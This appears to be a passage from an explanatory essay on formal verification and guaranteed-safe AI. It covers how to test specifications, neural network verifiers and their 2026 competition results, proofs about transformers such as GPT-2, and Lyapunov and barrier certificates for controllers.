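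Flawed specifications can still help find bugs. *Specula* (2026) reports that an AI tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems. The tool wrote specifications and found most of the bugs by exploring the states that each design could reach. Its developers reported 89 of the bugs to the systems' maintainers, who have confirmed 68 so far. A wrong specification does little harm here, because people check each suspected bug and discard the false alarms. A successful proof produces no list of suspected bugs to check, so nothing in the result shows when the specification is too weak.

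### Testing the specification itself

One remedy is to try a specification on examples whose answers are already known. It should accept the right output for each input and reject wrong ones, which a tool can produce by altering right ones. Lahiri measures the second part as

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs that the specification rejects}}{\text{wrong outputs tried}}.$$

Before anyone writes a sorting program, its specification can be scored by how many wrong results it rejects. For the input [3, 1, 3], the four wrong results in the table above and [3, 1, 3] itself make five test cases. The specification that requires only order rejects just [3, 1, 3], so it scores 1 out of 5. With the missing clause added, it scores 5 out of 5.

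Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured how much such tests miss by damaging specifications that they had proved equivalent to the references. They kept 943 altered versions that the unchanged programs still satisfied. The tests, about 15 per problem, caught 771 of them, or 82%. Of the 415 that required too little of the result, the most dangerous kind of damage, the tests caught 334 and missed about one in five. In one case the researchers deleted the requirement that a number be above zero. The tests missed this because every invalid input they contained also broke some other rule.

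Deliberately broken programs can test a specification, as wrong outputs do. If a program with a known bug still passes verification, the specification is too weak or shares the bug. The 903 faulty C programs came from human contestants, so they contain mistakes that people make, which artificially introduced bugs may not resemble.

People are better at reviewing examples than formulas. Lahiri reports that automated tests found three specifications that human experts had labelled wrongly and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent. A tool called TiCoder shows the user a test on which several AI-written programs give different results. If the task is to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct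 judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small, used benchmark problems and was run by the team that built TiCoder.

AI reviewers are cheaper but less reliable. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. ARIA is also paying for tools that help people find such errors.

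An independent second specification can reveal errors that tests miss. Of the specifications that passed every test in the study by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, Verus could prove only 63% equivalent to the reference. But the reference itself may be wrong. The researchers selected 61 suspicious references for review and judged 36 probably defective. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had disagreed with it were equivalent to the repaired version.

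Amazon checks Cedar, its language for access rules, against a second description. According to Lean, engineers write a simple, executable model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run the model and the production code on the same inputs to look for differences. Amazon's engineers reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed four bugs and that this comparison and other automated tests had exposed 21 more. Because the comparison only finds differences, it can't detect a mistake that the model and the production code share.

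### Whether specifications are easier to check than code

Advocates of verification often say that people can check a short specification instead of a long program. Sorting is an example that supports them, because its two-clause specification fits every sorting method and stays the same when a faster program replaces a slow one. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis took twenty-odd lines, compared with 17 million lines of proof.

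For other software the saving is much smaller. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines, and its top-level specification had almost 5,000. Specifications are also harder to try out than programs. A programmer can run a program and see a wrong answer, but Agarwal and colleagues had to extend Verus before they could run many of the specifications.

Being able to write a program doesn't guarantee being able to specify it. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. When they asked the model for an ordinary program instead, it solved 153 of them (82%). The comparison covers writing specifications, not checking them, and models are trained on far more Python than Verus, which may explain part of the gap. But it is evidence against the idea that the specification is the easy part.

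The advocates' claim is most convincing when one short property covers a great deal of code. "This program never crashes" took little effort to state for 123 libraries, and "decompressing a compressed file returns the original" fits on one line. People can spend days examining statements this short. A hospital's drug-ordering system, by contrast, would need a specification with hundreds of rules about patients, doses and exceptions, and a proof checker cannot detect that a needed rule is missing.

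## Proofs about neural networks and physical systems

To prove that the hospital's dosing network never requests more than 400 milligrams, a tool has to bound the network's output over every possible patient record. Tools can now compute useful bounds for some networks with more than a hundred million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), but only for narrow properties, and they are still far from being able to handle frontier language models.

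### Bounding a network with two neurons

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Suppose the dosing network has a single input, a severity score $x$ between 0 and 2, and two neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x-1), \qquad \text{dose} = 300h_1 - 300h_2.$$

The dose rises with the score and levels off at 300 milligrams. The simplest way to look for a proof is to carry the range of scores through the network:

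1. The score is between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ is between 0 and 2.
2. $x-1$ is between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ is between 0 and 1.
3. The dose is therefore at most $300 \times 2 - 300 \times 0 = 600$ and at least $300 \times 0 - 300 \times 1 = -300$.

These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the limit of 400. A dose of 600 would require a score of 2 at the first neuron and 1 or less at the second. That is impossible because both neurons receive the same score, but the ranges don't capture this. The slack tends to build up in deeper networks. If each layer doubled it, ten layers would multiply it by 1,024.

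Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds. For scores up to 1, the second neuron outputs zero, so the dose is $300x$, which is at most 300. For scores above 1, both neurons are active and the dose is $300x - 300(x-1) = 300$. The dose is below 400 in both cases, which completes the proof.

Every neuron that could be active or inactive doubles the number of possible cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers therefore use a method called branch and bound. They split a case only if its bounds are too loose to prove the property, and drop it as soon as its bounds are tight enough.

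The best tools also track linear formulas instead of plain ranges. In the example, $h_2$ is never less than $x-1$, so the dose is never more than $300x - 300(x-1) = 300$. This proves the limit without splitting.

Some small networks remain hard to verify however good the bounds are, because a network can encode a SAT problem. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The expression $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$ is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a specification can use it to rule out the values in between. The rest of the network computes whether the formula is true. A tool that could verify every such network quickly could also solve every SAT problem quickly. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 means that 3-SAT does not require fully exponential time, but the case splitting in current tools can still take that long.

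### What the 2026 competition measured

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part in 2025. Eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are some of its results:

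| Task | Parameters | Input variables | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photo classification (VGG16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classification (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
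| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The tools have become much better at the collision-avoidance problems. When researchers first tried to verify these networks, the problems took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

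VGG16, an image classifier, was the largest network in the competition. The property to be proved, called robustness, was that its label for a particular photo stays the same when the colours of certain pixels change within a set range. In some problems only one pixel could change, and in others all of them could. Robustness is popular with researchers partly because it is easy to specify, whereas nobody can write a specification for "the photo contains a dog". A proof of robustness does not show that the label is right, and it covers only one photo and slight variations of it.

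Even this limited guarantee reduces accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen supplied the competition with classifiers he had trained to be provably robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories. One, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 (under 1%) in every colour value, labelled 83.5% of photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% of photos would keep the right label under any such change. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

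The sentence classifiers are closer to people's concerns about chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing several paraphrases. It found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because a box also contains points between the paraphrases. The proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

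Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers created with Claude Code in two months, came second and gave none. A counterexample is easy to confirm by running the network, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check. The organisers want to require this eventually, but until then users have to trust the whole verifier.

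### Proofs about transformers

Language models are transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound than those of networks like VGG16. Their attention mechanism multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, and the results determine how much weight each word gets. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, a tool that treats the two factors of $x \times x$ as unrelated gives the product a lower bound of −1, although no square is negative.

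The small transformers in the table had two or three layers. One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 of their properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This is weak evidence that ACT is better, because the test excluded nearly all problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other tests.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked on a much larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They asked whether its behaviour stays the same when the numbers that represent each word change slightly. Their method keeps track of products as polynomials and uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three words lie in these ranges:

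$$0.5 \le w_1 \le 0.7, \qquad 0.3 \le w_2 \le 0.5, \qquad 0.2 \le w_3 \le 0.4.$$

The first word always has the most weight, because the first and third words together have at least 0.7 of the total, which leaves at most 0.3 for the second. Taken separately, the ranges would allow the first two words to tie at 0.5.

The method can reveal differences that ordinary inspection misses. Earlier researchers had classified two of GPT-2's attention heads (parts that each compute their own weights) as doing the same job, detecting repeated names. Under tiny changes, one head provably kept its focus in all 60 test sentences, the other in only one.

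However, the changes were only 3–7% as large as the smallest change that turns one word into another, so the only actual text each guarantee covers is the original sentence. The results for the whole model also fall short of a full proof because they depend on an error that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) allow words to be replaced with synonyms, but they analyse one layer at a time. They study simplified networks trained to imitate a layer so that people can label what the layer is doing. Replacing a word with a synonym can change these labels. In one example, they changed from cultivating a pathogen to workplace culture, which could mislead a safety auditor.

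Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far an imitation of a model's layer can differ from the real layer, in models of up to about two billion parameters. Training one GPT-2 imitation with verification in mind lowered the limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its twenty most active features provably stayed among the top twenty when the wording changed. Verifying a whole model would require showing that each layer's outputs stay within the range assumed for the next layer. For one GPT-2 layer, the range Ladner and Althoff can handle is about five times too small.

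Small errors can also grow as they pass through a model. If each of 22 layers could double an error, it could grow about four-million-fold in total. *BlockCert* (2025) includes a Lean proof of how such errors combine, but to apply it to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the researchers have to assume limits on error growth that they can't prove. They state that they offer no guarantee for all inputs.

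People most want to know how likely a language model is to produce something dangerous, but *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on verifying transformers has concentrated on robustness. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) describes a way to bound the probability of unwanted outputs from a version of GPT-2 that plans manufacturing steps. The method explores outputs the model could produce and adds up their probabilities. Suppose the explored outputs account for 98% of the total probability, and the ones that break a rule account for 1%. The chance of breaking the rule is then between 1% and 3%, depending on the unexplored 2%.

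This kind of result is much closer to a safety specification, but each calculation covers only one input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs that are just ten of these long. Manufacturing also has the advantage of exact rules. A program can check whether a plan calls for drilling a hole before the part is in place, but it can't check whether an answer to a stranger will cause harm.

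The size gap is also large. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says a large language model has about a trillion parameters, 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and at least 13 million times as many as the small photo-classifying transformers in the competition. Size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, as VGG16 shows, but the properties proved for language models are also much weaker than the ones people need.

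### Verifying a program extracted from the network

Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to avoid the problem by turning what a network has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark's talk gives what he calls a toy example. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and their software analyzed it and produced a Python program that did the same job. They then proved in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those used in training.

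The proof applies to the extracted program, so it protects only people who run that program instead of the network. It also needs a specification, which is obvious for addition but not for recognising a face.

Another approach is to restrict a transformer during training so that it can be converted directly into Python. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes an extracted program that correctly reached a count of seven but gave the wrong answer because seven was not one of its possible outputs. Someone reading the code can find this cause, which a test score would not reveal. However, the restriction can reduce accuracy when training forces the network's gradual choices to become definite ones.

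Researchers can also extract programs from normally trained transformers. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) describes a translation that preserves a model's behaviour exactly if one of its components, layer normalisation, acts linearly. The programs are often short and readable, but they come from small models trained on formal problems. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports, in its survey of related work, that methods with formal guarantees still work only on small models.

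Understanding a network can also shorten a proof about the network itself. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, a brute-force proof has to run the network on 16.8 million inputs. An accurate explanation of how the network works lets a proof cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. The main obstacle to short proofs was errors with no pattern to explain them. A short proof has to assume the worst about each error, and these assumptions add up.

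The most impressive recent result is a proof about only one part of a larger system. In *Attention at Absolute Zero*, Mohsenvand (2026) attached a small trained layer to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model reads statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and the layer works out who is whose ancestor. The layer was trained on at most 16 statements at a time, but it answered every question correctly when given 1,000, while the language model's accuracy on its own fell to 44%. Each trained layer amounts to a finite table, so two finite checks can establish that it is correct for any number of statements. The checks succeeded for all 23 layers that had learned the task correctly, and Lean confirmed nine of the proofs.

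These proofs assume that the language model has read the statements correctly. In a related test on family stories written by people, the layer got every story with five to ten relations right when it was given a correct diagram of the relationships. The combined system, working from the text, got only 65% of the test stories right. A proof about the reasoning does not help when the model misreads the text, and nobody has a specification for reading text correctly.

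### Certificates for controllers

Proofs about physical systems must cover behaviour over time, because a control action that seems reasonable now may still cause a crash ten seconds later. Nobody can simulate every possible future, so control engineers use certificates to prove claims about that behaviour.

A **Lyapunov function** proves that a system settles down. It gives each state $x$ a number $V(x)$, which works like a height. The number is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

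$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and }\ V(x') < V(x) \ \text{ for } x \ne 0,$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A **barrier certificate** proves that a system never becomes unsafe. It is a function $B$ that is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, and no step can take it from zero or below to a positive value.

Take the electricity grid again, and let $x$ be the difference between its frequency and 50 hertz. Suppose that every second the controller halves the difference, while changes in demand add a disturbance $w$ of up to 0.2 hertz in either direction:

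$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}x + w, \qquad |w| \le 0.2.$$

If demand is steady, $w$ is zero and $V(x) = x^2$ is a Lyapunov function, because $V(x') = x^2/4$. The frequency therefore returns to 50 hertz.

When demand varies, the frequency never settles completely, but a barrier certificate can show that it stays within the safe limit of 0.5 hertz. Suppose it starts within 0.3 hertz of the target, and let $B(x) = |x| - 0.4$. This is negative in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state. If the difference is at most 0.4 now, then a second later it is at most

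$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4.$$

So $B$ never becomes positive, and the grid stays safe forever. Although the proof is about only one step, it covers every possible sequence of disturbances.

For more complicated systems, finding a certificate by hand is hard, so researchers train a neural network to propose one. A network can represent $|x|$, for example, with two ReLU neurons, because $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Suppose the first proposal is $|x| - 0.3$. A verifier searches for a state that breaks the rules and finds that $x = 0.3$ with $w = 0.2$ leads to 0.35. The researchers add this counterexample to the training data and try again. Any threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 would pass. Nobody has to trust the training, because the verifier checks the final proposal over all states in the chosen region.

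*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to check these conditions with the tool that won the competition. The tool bounds each condition over a region of states, and splits the region wherever the bounds are too loose. Checking gets harder as the number of variables grows. Dividing each variable's range into ten parts gives 100 boxes for two variables, a million for six, and $10^{20}$ for twenty. The tool usually needs far fewer because it doesn't split every variable evenly, but certifying large systems remains difficult.

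In the competition, the quadrotor problems modeled a four-rotor drone that could move only in a vertical plane, using six variables and a Lyapunov function. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the properties. The other set of certificates covered common control tasks with two to six variables. Half of its 12 problems had counterexamples, perhaps because some of the networks were early versions that the researchers had not yet fine-tuned.

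The grid-planning networks had up to 402 inputs, but they aren't comparable to the other networks. They predict how to run the generators for a given demand, and the verifier checks how badly the prediction could violate limits on power lines and voltages. The proof covers only this one step, so it doesn't show what happens to the grid afterwards.

### Where the model of the environment comes from

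Every certificate depends on a rule for calculating the next state, and this rule is the world model that sceptics and supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue about. Engineers usually start with physical equations and measure quantities such as mass and drag. For the quadrotor, researchers then trained a small neural network to approximate the equations, because the verifiers handle ReLU neurons better than trigonometric functions. The proof therefore depends on two approximations. Researchers can mathematically bound the difference between the network and the equations, but they can only find out how well the equations describe a real drone by taking measurements.

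Cameras make the model harder to justify. One set of competition problems concerned a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images of the taxiway. Nobody has equations that predict a camera's images, so researchers trained another network to generate them from the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 problems. But their proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it cannot produce a snow-covered taxiway, the proofs do not apply when there is snow on the taxiway.

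A small error in the model can invalidate a certificate. If the largest disturbance on the example grid were 0.3 hertz instead of 0.2, three such disturbances in a row could push the frequency from 50 hertz to 50.525, which is outside the safe range.

The certificate assumes that large disturbances never happen. For a system in service, the evidence for this assumption would be statistical and would have to come from operating records. If large disturbances occur independently, the operators need about three years of records without one to be 95% confident that they happen less than once a year on average.

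The competition's control problems include no such records, so they test the verifiers but not the models. Monitors and backup controllers are meant to catch errors like the poor braking model that let attackers steer a HACMS vehicle into obstacles.
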